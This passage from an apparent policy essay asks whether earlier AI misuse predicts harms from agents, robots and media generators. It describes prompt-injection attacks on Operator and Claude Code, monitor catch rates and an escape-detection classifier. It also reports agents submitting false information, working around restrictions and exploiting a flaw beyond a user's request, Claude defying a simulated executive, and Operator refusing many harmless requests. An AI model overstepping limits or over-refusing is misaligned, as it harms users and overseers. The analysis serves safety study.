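| Users may commit fraud or send spam on a larger scale | Anthropic disrupted fraud, but nobody has counted agent-run spam | Hit on type, size unknown |
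| Websites and emails may contain planted instructions | Researchers demonstrated attacks, and criminals later stole credentials this way | Hit |
| The model may make harmful mistakes, such as buying the wrong item | Agents submitted false information and worked around restrictions | Hit on category, miss on cause |
| Cybersecurity risk is "Low" | Anthropic reported agent-run extortion about seven months later | Miss, if read as a forecast for all agents |
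| Users may try to buy illegal goods or trade stocks | Neither is among the seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report | Possible false alarms |

Prompt injection is the clearest successful prediction. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios in which prompt injection had worked on earlier versions of the model. The attacks worked on the final model in 23 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent before OpenAI added protections. A separate monitor caught 99 per cent of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. While Operator was still a research preview, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* showed that such an attack could make the agent reveal a user's data.

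Real thefts followed. Anthropic reports that the Russian-speaking extortionist planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over credentials for several AI services. Defences also remained incomplete. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a researcher who got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80 per cent of attempts. Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed. The 80 per cent and OpenAI's 23 per cent come from different attacks on different products, so the higher figure is not evidence that the problem grew worse.

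OpenAI's forecast about mistakes was less accurate than the category's name suggests. OpenAI ran Operator without protections on 100 typical tasks and found 13 troublesome errors, eight of which were easy to reverse. The other five were an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date, a wrong food order and two cases of labels removed from emails in bulk. These errors were slips, in which the model failed to do what it was trying to do. The agent in the gym case competently pursued its user's goal, but it used illegitimate means and went beyond the request.

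The difference affects the choice of safeguard. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails, and estimated that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. Confirmation lets a user cancel a wrong food order, but a user asked "Book this class?" will probably agree, because the question doesn't mention that the agent exploited a flaw to make the booking possible. The confirmation would help only if it described how the agent had reached that point.

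The "Low" rating for cybersecurity applied only to Operator, so later attacks with other companies' agents do not refute it. OpenAI carried over the rating from GPT-4o, the model on which Operator was built. It did not retest for hacking ability because it considered browsing with a cursor and keyboard the only new capability. Operator also failed many of its tests of autonomy because it misread long strings of characters on the screen. ChatGPT agent, released six months later, had a tool for running code, which presumably made that weakness less important. A low rating can therefore become outdated as soon as a company gives a similar model different tools.

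It is difficult to judge whether some of the predictions were false alarms. OpenAI prohibited automated stock trading, and Operator refused 97 per cent of test requests involving illicit activity or prohibited purchases. If people rarely used agents for these purposes, the restrictions may have been the reason. Mistaken refusals are easier to measure. In a standard test, Operator refused 45 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4o.

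OpenAI reduced wrongful refusals fairly quickly. For the version of Operator it released in May 2025, it reported that wrongful refusals in tests of agent tasks had fallen from 30 to 13 per cent, while refusals of illicit activity had risen from 97 to 100 per cent. At least on OpenAI's own tests, the early caution was not necessary for safety.

### Malware, trading programs and employees

Media generators were a natural reference class for agents because the same companies made both, often from the same models, but other classes are more similar to agents in what they do.

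Malware, which is software written to damage or misuse computers, is a better guide to the intrusions than deepfakes are. It shows that criminals automate attacks, sell tools to less skilled people and strike any vulnerable target they can find. An unusual feature of the 2026 attacks also has a precedent in malware. Anthropic describes attackers who stole AI access keys and used them to continue their attacks at the victims' expense, much as criminals have long used malware to run their own programs on victims' computers. Malware is a poor guide to the false tip or the gym booking, though, because the people who write it intend the harm. Conventional malware also follows instructions written beforehand, whereas an agent can adapt its plan to an unfamiliar network.

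Automated trading is a better precedent for harm that happens quickly and without malice. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A forecaster who started from that case would have recommended limits on what a program can do and a means of stopping it immediately. Anthropic later added a similar safeguard to its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But a trading program performs a few kinds of action in a market with known rules and does not take instructions from strangers' emails, so the forecaster would not have learned from it that an agent might write to the police or obey such an email.

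Employees with delegated authority hold permissions, interpret vague instructions, take shortcuts to meet a target and sometimes transfer money because a fraudster emailed them pretending to be the boss. This class therefore predicts both prompt injection and persistence, and it comes with familiar remedies: spending limits, access only to the files a job requires, and a second person's approval for large payments. Employees also occasionally disobey for reasons of conscience. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports on a test in which a simulated chief executive told Claude to stop raising the alarm about an unsafe product, and Claude continued. The test shows that such disobedience is possible, but because researchers constructed the scenario, it gives little idea of how often this would happen at work.

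Agents differ from employees in how they can be deterred and how widely one attack can be reused. An employee knows that submitting a false police report could mean losing a job or going to prison. An agent has no comparable stake, so the deterrent has to work on its developer or user. Copies of one model also share the same weaknesses, whereas employees differ enough that a con artist who fools one clerk may fail with the next. After finding an attack that worked against one AI company, the Russian-speaking extortionist repeated it against about 30 others with slight changes.

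## Robots: when the output is physical movement

Developers have begun to control robots with the kind of model used in chatbots and software agents. A robot can injure a passer-by who has never used AI, so a mistaken forecast may do more harm than it did with images or text. Forecasters also have much less evidence, because journalists and police have recorded very few cases of someone deliberately using a robot to harm another person.

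### Turning words into movements

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys models that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, and treats Google DeepMind's RT-2 as the turning point. RT-2 generates movements the same way it generates words. It represents each small movement of a robot arm as eight whole numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in angle, one for the gripper and one that marks the end of the task. A program converts these into motor commands, the camera takes another picture, and the model generates the next eight numbers. The developers trained RT-2 on web material and recordings of robots, which helps it handle objects that do not appear in the recordings.

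A filter can usually recognise a threatening letter from its words, but it can tell much less from the eight numbers that specify a robot's movement. The same movement may push a knife through a carrot or into somebody's hand, so the danger depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. *HazardArena* (2026) isolates this problem with pairs of scenes that require the same movement, which is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. When the researchers trained models only on safe examples, the models became better at moving objects but did not learn when not to move them, so they also became more capable of doing harm. In laboratory tests, some model-controlled robots have accepted harmful commands.

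Some chatbot safeguards also work on robots. A developer can reject openly violent instructions, and a developer that hosts the model can keep logs and close accounts. But a filter on instructions will pass "hand me the kettle" even if a toddler is standing in the way. To catch that, the developer needs a check that considers the robot's surroundings. *HazardArena* evaluates one in which a vision-language model acts as a safety layer while the robot is working. None of these safeguards help if a person steers the robot by remote control, because the operator gives the model no instruction to refuse.

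Robots also allow some simple protections that text generators do not, such as a speed limit. The energy of a moving limb is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 3-kilogram leg carries 37.5 joules at 5 metres per second but only 1.5 joules at 1 metre per second. Limiting speed therefore makes a kick much less harmful whatever caused it, and nobody has to interpret the scene. It does not prevent harms that a robot can cause while moving slowly, such as turning on the gas.

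### Humanoid incidents in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, a humanoid robot made by Unitree lurched towards people behind a crowd barrier at a festival in China. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an entry in an online incident catalogue with an AI-written summary, places the event in Tianjin and describes an attack on someone who had held out a hand. ScienceAlert places it in Taishan, in southern China, and notes a dispute over whether the robot attacked anyone or merely tripped. These records are unlikely to establish what caused the sudden movement, since they disagree even about the city.

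Two other incidents happened during tests. heise's *Malfunction* reports that one humanoid lashed out in a laboratory, probably because of an error in its code. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicked an engineer in December 2025.

Another G1 kicked a young boy in the stomach at a Children's Day show in Urumqi on 1 June 2026. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* reports that he had wandered too close to a pre-scripted martial arts routine. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, a barrier would have prevented the kick where a better model would not.

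Only one of the five incidents looks like misuse. Police suspect two young men of using a robot to grope a 16-year-old girl and make sexual gestures towards her in Cologne on the night of 10 October 2026. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that the suspects, aged 16 and 19, allegedly filmed the incident and streamed it online with commentary. At the time of the report, police had not charged either suspect and were still examining whether somebody had programmed the robot's movements beforehand or controlled them live. A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us", and Euronews asked in *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026) whether existing criminal law was adequate for it.

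Someone who had studied fake nudes would have correctly predicted the sexual purpose, the young suspects, the female victim and the online audience. But someone who knew only about ordinary street harassment, which has the same purpose and similar victims, could have predicted nearly as much. AI may also have played little part. If the suspects steered the robot themselves, its software may have done little more than keep it upright, and safety training in a language model would have made no difference.

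Five incidents cannot establish how often such incidents happen. News coverage favours those caught on camera, such as a robot kicking someone, and heise notes that laboratory malfunctions usually stay out of public view. Nobody publishes the number of hours that humanoids spend among people, so we cannot calculate a rate.

### Robots compared with generators

The table compares the two on five properties that affect how much harm someone can do by misusing them. The Grok figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The price is for a DJI Romo robot vacuum, as reported in Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums*.

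| Property | Generators | Robots | Effect on a forecast based on generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per copy | Almost nothing for another image | About $2,000 for one vacuum | Overstates the risk |
| Speed of spread | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (Grok) | Limited by the number of machines within reach of victims | Overstates the risk |
| Traceability | Poor when people run open-weight models | Police can seize the machine, but a remote operator may be far away | Usually overstates the risk |
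| Reversibility | A false story can be corrected, but copies of an intimate image persist | An injury may be permanent | Understates the risk |
| Recall | Immediate for hosted models, impossible for open weights | Slow for hardware, faster for connected software | Depends on the product |

Robots cause harm far more slowly than image generators. A robot that harmed somebody every ten minutes, day and night, would have harmed 1,584 people in the 11 days that Grok took to produce its images. To match Grok's total, a misuser would need about 1,900 such robots, all near potential victims and all undetected. Nobody can confiscate every copy of a picture, but police in Cologne ended the robot's use that night when they found it in the boot of a car and confiscated it.

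These limits weaken if an attacker can take over other people's machines, because the attacker doesn't have to buy or deploy the hardware and can act from another country. A forecaster should therefore treat a robot that works only under local control very differently from a fleet controlled from a company's server. The server connection makes an attack on the fleet faster, but it also makes repair faster because the company can send a correction to every machine at once.

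Robots will probably cause fewer incidents than generators, but more severe ones. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* stresses that unsafe movements can have irreversible consequences. A robot can also injure people without deceiving them, whereas the need to deceive viewers was an obstacle for fake election videos. The recorded harms from generators are mostly to reputations, finances and privacy, so they give almost no information about injuries. A forecaster who extrapolates from them will probably overestimate the number of incidents and underestimate how serious each one is. Those errors do not cancel out, because a safeguard against frequent minor harms, such as a reporting button, is useless against a rare but severe injury.

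### Factory robots, driverless cars and drones

Industrial robots have the longest injury record. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Most of the robots were stationary, and many victims were doing maintenance when the machine struck them. The Urumqi kick had a similar cause, since a person came within reach of a machine following its program. But factories keep the public away from robots and train the people who work near them. The low death rate reflects those precautions and may not hold in public places such as a botanical garden.

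Automated vehicles are closer to humanoids in one respect, because they move among strangers who never agreed to be near them. Cruise's cars were in six to eight reported collisions a month in California before the company suspended operations in October 2023, a few weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The case suggests that one serious accident can take a whole fleet off the road, whereas image models are much harder to withdraw once people have downloaded them. The monthly figures are a poor basis for estimating injuries by humanoids, though, because they include minor collisions and because a car is much heavier and faster than a walking robot.

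Neither class gives reason to expect deliberate attacks, but people have used drones for them. The Chinese company DJI started selling its first Phantom, a camera drone for hobbyists, in January 2013. About four years later, in early 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul were dropping grenades from small commercial drones. Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, explains that the war in Ukraine has since sped up the development of such machines. Europol, the European Union's police agency, now reports that drug cartels and extremist groups train with low-cost drones, according to To Vima. The Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* adds that, according to the agency, criminals are increasingly using both drones and robots.

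Drones may still be a misleading precedent for humanoids. A small drone is fairly cheap and can carry a payload over fences, while a walking robot is slow, conspicuous and easy to obstruct. An attacker who can already buy a drone gains little from a humanoid, so the humanoid adds little to the risk of attack. That could change if humanoids became cheap and common inside buildings, where drones are awkward to use.

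No single reference class was clearly the best guide to the five humanoid incidents. Industrial robots and automated vehicles would have prepared a forecaster for the four without apparent malice, but not for the one in Cologne. Drones would have prompted the forecaster to consider malicious operators, but the forecaster would probably have predicted smuggling or attacks, not harassment for an online audience. Sexual imagery was the closest guide to the offence in Cologne but would not have helped predict the kicks. It is therefore sensible to choose a reference class for each harm instead of one for robots as a whole.

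### Cameras and microphones in the home

Some harms carry over to robots because they do not depend on movement. A household robot needs sensors to find its way, and anyone who gains access to them can watch and listen to the people it serves.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had tried to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a video game controller. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted a token, a piece of data that proved ownership of that one machine. The servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could view live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. Azdoufal gained this access for no more than the price of one vacuum, while the others were worth about $14 million in total at Gadget Review's price.

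Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI released several fixes, although Gadget Review says some gaps remained. The case therefore shows only that misuse was possible. Hackers exploited a similar opportunity in May 2024, when they took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers, as Australia's public broadcaster reported that October.

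The motives for spying and harassment are the same as before, and a blackmailer could use an intimate recording from a bedroom at least as effectively as a fake. Much of the risk already exists, because most homes contain phones and laptops with cameras. A robot adds a map of the home and can move to the room where somebody is. Europol also describes a hypothetical future in which hackers use care robots to gather information about vulnerable adults or children, or to manipulate them. The hackers would need only the kind of access that Azdoufal obtained and a robot that its owner trusts.

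*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity. That focus suits harms such as kicks reasonably well, but it leaves less research on cybersecurity failures, where one mistake on a server can affect thousands of homes.

### What machinery law requires before sale

Robot makers enter a market that already has safety rules, unlike the makers of early image generators. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to assess risks before sale, remove hazards where they can, add protection against hazards they can't remove, and warn users about any remaining risks.

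The assessment must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a broader idea than deliberate harm. It means any use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour", such as a child climbing on a machine. Manufacturers must also design control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a dangerous situation. For machines that learn and act with some autonomy, the rules go further:

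- the control system must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space;
- it must be possible to correct the machine at all times;
- software that makes safety decisions must allow the recording of data about them, which must be kept for a year.

These rules fit injuries much better than the other harms in the record. The European Union defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so spying through a camera does not obviously qualify. The regulation also excludes many household appliances that other product laws cover, probably including robot vacuums. The clause on malicious third parties would apply to a hacker who made a humanoid hit someone, but not to an owner who did so. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer must prevent an unwanted touch that causes no injury.

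Most machines must have an emergency stop, which is harder to provide on a robot that has to keep its balance. Cutting the power to a factory arm usually makes it safer, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. The regulation requires a stop that creates no additional risks, but engineers need a detailed standard for designing and testing one. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

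MTA, a British manufacturing association, described the resulting gaps when it proposed a new International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard. The table also includes the current draft of that standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Risks from robots that move around |
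| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must actively balance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Homes, streets and robots whose travel a person controls remotely |

The draft would not have covered a humanoid on a street in Cologne even if it had been finished. Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write it, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely. ISO is also updating its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed version contains no limits or test methods. According to the trade site Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, only China has a complete national standard specifically for humanoids.

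The tests are still at an early stage. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes the safety of vision-language-action models under strict constraints as largely unverified. It reports an evaluation of ten models in which more varied training produced safer movements, but the models still often planned poor paths or misunderstood what the task required. A manufacturer can therefore measure a motor's force quite precisely but has no accepted way to show that the model will use that force sensibly.

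European rules specific to AI in machinery will arrive later than the Machinery Regulation. An amendment published in July 2026 moved machinery out of the direct scope of the European Union's AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline, more than 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. The consumer group BEUC objected that the change creates "dangerous loopholes", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Companies benefit from not having to satisfy two overlapping laws, but until the new requirements arrive, safety will depend more on the general duties to assess risk and limit movement.

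Machinery law also explicitly requires the use of precedent. When the Commission decides which categories need stricter checks, it must consider past harm, serious close calls and at least four years of accident data. Humanoids have little such history, but a category with a serious inherent risk can also go on the strictest list because existing methods of assessing a new technology are uncertain. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an independent body must assess everything on that list. The list already includes self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, such as detecting a person and stopping. It does not automatically include robots that use machine learning to choose their movements but rely on conventional safety equipment, so a humanoid could reach the public without an independent examination of the model that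 directs it.

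## Whether precedent justifies safeguards before release

A developer who is certain that criminals will misuse a new product may still have no good reason to restrict it, because the criminals might easily evade the restriction or its drawbacks might outweigh the harm. A good forecast therefore supports only the first two premises of the argument from precedent. The other two are that a safeguard would reduce the harm and that this reduction would outweigh the safeguard's drawbacks. Both depend on how well safeguards work.

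### When a safeguard pays

Let *p* be the chance that the harm will occur, *L* the loss if it does, *e* the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, and *C* the safeguard's cost, including any delay to useful products. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It pays if this is more than *C*, which is the same as saying that

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100, and the safeguard costs 6 and prevents 30 per cent of that loss. The threshold is 6/(0.3 × 100), or 0.2, so the safeguard is worth adopting if the harm is more than 20 per cent likely.

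Displacement lowers *e* because some blocked misusers do the same harm with another tool. In the example, the safeguard might block 60 per cent of the misuse, but half of the blocked misusers might switch tools. The table shows what happens if more of them switch.

| Blocked misusers who switch tools | Share of loss prevented (*e*) | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.4 |
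| 90% | 0.06 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the safeguard would not pay even if the harm were certain.

Precedent is mostly evidence about *p*, the chance that a harm transfers. For a harm that transferred at all three earlier transitions, Laplace's rule puts *p* between 2/3 and 4/5. Both figures are well above 0.4, but neither is high enough to justify a safeguard if 90 per cent of misusers switch. So for the best-documented harms, it hardly matters which estimate is right. The case for a safeguard depends mainly on how many misusers it would stop, and a record of harms contains little evidence about that.

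### Marginal risk

The size of *L* depends on what would happen without the new system. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that already exists without the new model, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

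Marginal risk and displacement both account for misusers having other tools. Suppose fraudsters would steal 100 with a new voice generator and would have stolen 50 with older ones. The marginal loss is 50, and a safeguard that blocks 60 per cent of the misuse prevents a loss of 30. An analyst who starts from the full 100 and assumes that half of the blocked fraudsters switch also gets 30. But an analyst who starts from 50 and then allows for switching gets 15, because this deducts the effect of the older tools twice.

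The marginal risk framework is useful for avoiding blaming a new product for harms that already existed, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for deciding on releases. Several releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, as the successive versions of GPT-2 illustrate. The framework also requires evidence that may not exist until people have used the system, so the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Most systems will pass if critics must show that the marginal risk is high, but most will fail if developers must show that it is low.

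### Waiting to learn

The threshold formula assumes that the developer must either add the safeguard before release or never add it. A developer that hosts its system can also release it without the safeguard, watch for misuse, and add the safeguard if harm appears.

Suppose the chance of harm is 30 per cent and the other figures are as before. The table gives the expected total of losses and safeguard costs, assuming the safeguard costs the same no matter when the developer adds it.

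| Choice | Calculation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Never add the safeguard | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Add it before release | 6 + 0.3 × 70 | 27 |
| Add it after 20% of the loss has occurred | 0.3 × (20 + 0.7 × 80 + 6) | 24.6 |
| Add it after 60% of the loss has occurred | 0.3 × (60 + 0.7 × 40 + 6) | 28.2 |

A quick reaction is the best choice, because there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody will need the safeguard. Acting before release becomes better if at least 47 per cent of the loss would occur before the developer reacted. A developer releasing open weights can choose only from the first two rows, so it should add the safeguard, even though a host with the same forecast might reasonably wait.

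Waiting until after release to add safeguards is harder to justify when the harm can't be reversed. A bank can sometimes recall a fraudulent payment, but once an intimate image has spread, it may be too late to prevent most of the harm. In the Grok episode, images spread within days.

The British academic David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it and changing it is expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct. On this view, staged release of a hosted system is attractive even when the forecast is poor, because the developer can still change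 or withdraw the system. Releasing weights requires more confidence because the developer can't recall them.

Supporters of precaution give more weight to the harm of acting too late. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, held that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The formula supports this view because a larger loss lowers the threshold for acting. If the loss in the first example were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. But anyone could then justify almost any safeguard by imagining a large enough loss. A claim that *L* is very large therefore needs support from recorded harm or from a specific account of how the harm would happen.

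The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, described two approaches that might ease the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. Some developers and governments commit in advance to specific measures if new evidence of a risk appears, while others require evidence of safety before a release. The first approach makes waiting safer if someone is looking for the evidence and the developer can still change the product after release, so the second is a better fit for open-weight models.

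### Voice Engine

OpenAI used a long delay as a safeguard for Voice Engine, a system that could clone a voice from a 15-second recording. The company developed the system in late 2022 and began testing it privately with a few partners in late 2023. In March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* explained that the company would preview the system but not release it widely, because of the potential for misuse.

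The partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It believed that any broad release should also include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would not imitate.

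More than a year later, BGR reported that only a short list of partners had access to Voice Engine. In December 2025, OpenAI announced "broader access" to a service called Custom Voices but still limited it to eligible customers (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). Custom Voices does the same job as Voice Engine, although OpenAI's instructions for developers don't connect the two by name. OpenAI now requires anyone copying a voice from a recording to provide a second recording in which the speaker reads a fixed consent statement, and the two voices must match.

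The delay probably didn't prevent much organised fraud. ElevenLabs had offered voice cloning to the public for 14 months when OpenAI made its announcement, and somebody had used it to imitate President Biden two months before the announcement. Other companies have since entered the market. xAI, for example, lets customers in most of the United States upload a sample and start using the voice immediately. Fraudsters whom OpenAI turned away could use another service, though this doesn't show how many did.

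The delay may have done more to prevent casual abuse. BGR's writer worried that ordinary people would clone a friend's voice for fun and make it say anything. Someone who would never look for a specialist service might well try a new button in ChatGPT. If so, releasing Voice Engine would have added more risk than the list of its competitors suggests. But there are no public figures on how often people misused the system in testing, so this is a guess about what people would have done if OpenAI had released it.

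The delay most hurt people who had good uses for Voice Engine but no partnership. Doctors in the trial had used it to restore the voice of a young patient who could no longer speak fluently because of a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. The later consent check would have burdened most users much less than the delay did, but not her. OpenAI warns that the check fails if the speaker departs at all from the consent sentence, so a patient who can no longer speak fluently would presumably need an exception.

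For most people, though, the check takes a few seconds, and fraudsters can't easily get around it. Faking the victim's consent recording would require another voice-cloning tool, and a fraudster who had one would have little need for OpenAI's. So the check can keep a service from adding much to fraud, even if it does nothing about fraud committed elsewhere.

### Sora 2 and the rule on likeness

When OpenAI released its second video generator in September 2025, it restricted whom the product could depict. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) named the non-consensual use of people's likenesses as a risk and described the rules at launch. Users could not alter existing videos or create videos of public figures from a written description. The system blocked depictions of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameos, in which the app scanned the person's face and let them choose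 who could use their likeness. Access was by invitation at first.

OpenAI tested its filters before release with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. The filters blocked 98.4 per cent of sexual videos that used a person's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4 per cent of acceptable videos in the same category. If real attempts had resembled the test, 10,000 of them would have produced 160 sexual videos. The test measured the filters' accuracy but not their effect on victims, so an estimate of *e* would also need to include people the rule deterred and people who went to another generator.

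Some failures appeared almost at once. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. TIME (2025) reported that Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, said it had bypassed the impersonation safeguards within 24 hours. Reality Defender has a commercial interest in finding such failures, but the Cranston videos are independent evidence that the opt-in rule sometimes failed.

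The likeness rule did not protect dead celebrities, and users flooded the app with videos of them, as *Forgiveness Before Permission* describes. OpenAI should have foreseen this, since the video of Suharto in Indonesia's 2024 election had already shown that people would want to recreate the dead. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, asked Sora 2 for videos advancing 20 known false claims and got realistic ones for 16 (80 per cent). A false news clip doesn't need to depict a real person, so even a perfect likeness rule would have stopped only some of these. The testers chose the 20 prompts, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary users made.

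OpenAI also put a visible watermark on Sora 2's videos. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that offered to remove it, and the three that its reporters tested removed it within seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this "predictable", because the same thing had happened to earlier models. His comment is weak evidence of foresight because he made it afterwards, but the precedent was already available. Precedents like this one, in which a safeguard failed, are the best guide to *e* and perhaps the most neglected part of the record.

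After the Cranston videos, OpenAI agreed to work on stronger protections with SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and with leading talent agencies. It later loosened another part of the rule. By March 2026, users could turn uploaded photographs of family and friends into videos after declaring that they had consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Users could easily make a false declaration, so most of the protection now came from the filters, which OpenAI made stricter for these videos.

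Sora closed a month later. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* attributes the closure to a broader cut to side projects that used a lot of server capacity, so it is not evidence that the safeguards had failed or made the product unattractive. xAI and Google continued to develop their own video generators. The worst of the Grok abuse had also occurred while Sora's restrictions were in force, because those restrictions applied only to OpenAI's product and could not protect Grok's victims.

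OpenAI could have learned much more from the change in March. It was able to trace videos back to Sora, and users could report any video they saw. It could have compared the number of confirmed complaints about unauthorised likenesses per million videos before and after users could upload photographs, which would have given a rough measure of what the stricter rule had prevented on Sora. Similar counts from other companies would have helped show whether misuse had moved to their tools. One month is a short period, but the comparison would have been better evidence than the filter's score or a handful of embarrassing examples.

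### Laws that act before and after publication

Laws can cover an entire market, which makes it harder to avoid a safeguard by switching suppliers. They differ greatly in when they take effect.

Britain has chosen to make it easier to test models before release. Creating child sexual abuse imagery is a crime there, so a developer who checked whether a model could produce it risked breaking the law. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment that would let it authorise developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to run these tests. The precedent for this is about as strong as any in the record, and the tests put little burden on legitimate users. But a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result, and offenders can still retrain an open-weight model that passed. If the tests work, models released after testing should turn up less often in offenders'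 discussions than untested ones. The number of authorised testers would show only that the measure had been adopted.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, applies after publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The removal duty doesn't depend on forecasts about generators. It applies regardless of which tool made the image, so switching from a hosted generator to an open-weight one doesn't help the offender.

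The law's weakness is delay, because a victim has to discover the image before asking for its removal. In the South Korean cases, pupils exchanged the images in private chat rooms. Even on a public platform, thousands of people may see or copy an image in 48 hours. The number of removals will not show whether the law works, because a rise could mean that platforms are responding better or that there are more images to remove. A better measure would be how many people view an image before it is removed, compared with the period before the law.

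The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. That threshold fits the record of misuse poorly, because image and voice generators typically need far less computing power. An amendment agreed in 2026 fits it better. It bans AI systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse imagery, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them from producing it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently for there to be any evidence of what it achieves.

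Europe is also extending liability, the duty to pay compensation for harm. Its strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. An advantage of liability is that lawmakers don't need to predict the harm, because developers have to make their own forecasts and pay if they are wrong.

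Product liability suits some harms much better than others. The European rules cover injury, property damage and loss of data, so they could help someone hurt by a defective robot. They don't cover purely financial losses, so they would not help a company tricked by a cloned voice into sending money. It may also be hard to show that a product was defective when it worked as designed and a criminal misused it.

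### Amodei, Sacks and the cost of early rules

The objection that early rules protect large companies became prominent again in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed American legislation based on five principles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside AI companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and controls on the pace of frontier development generally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that under the plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

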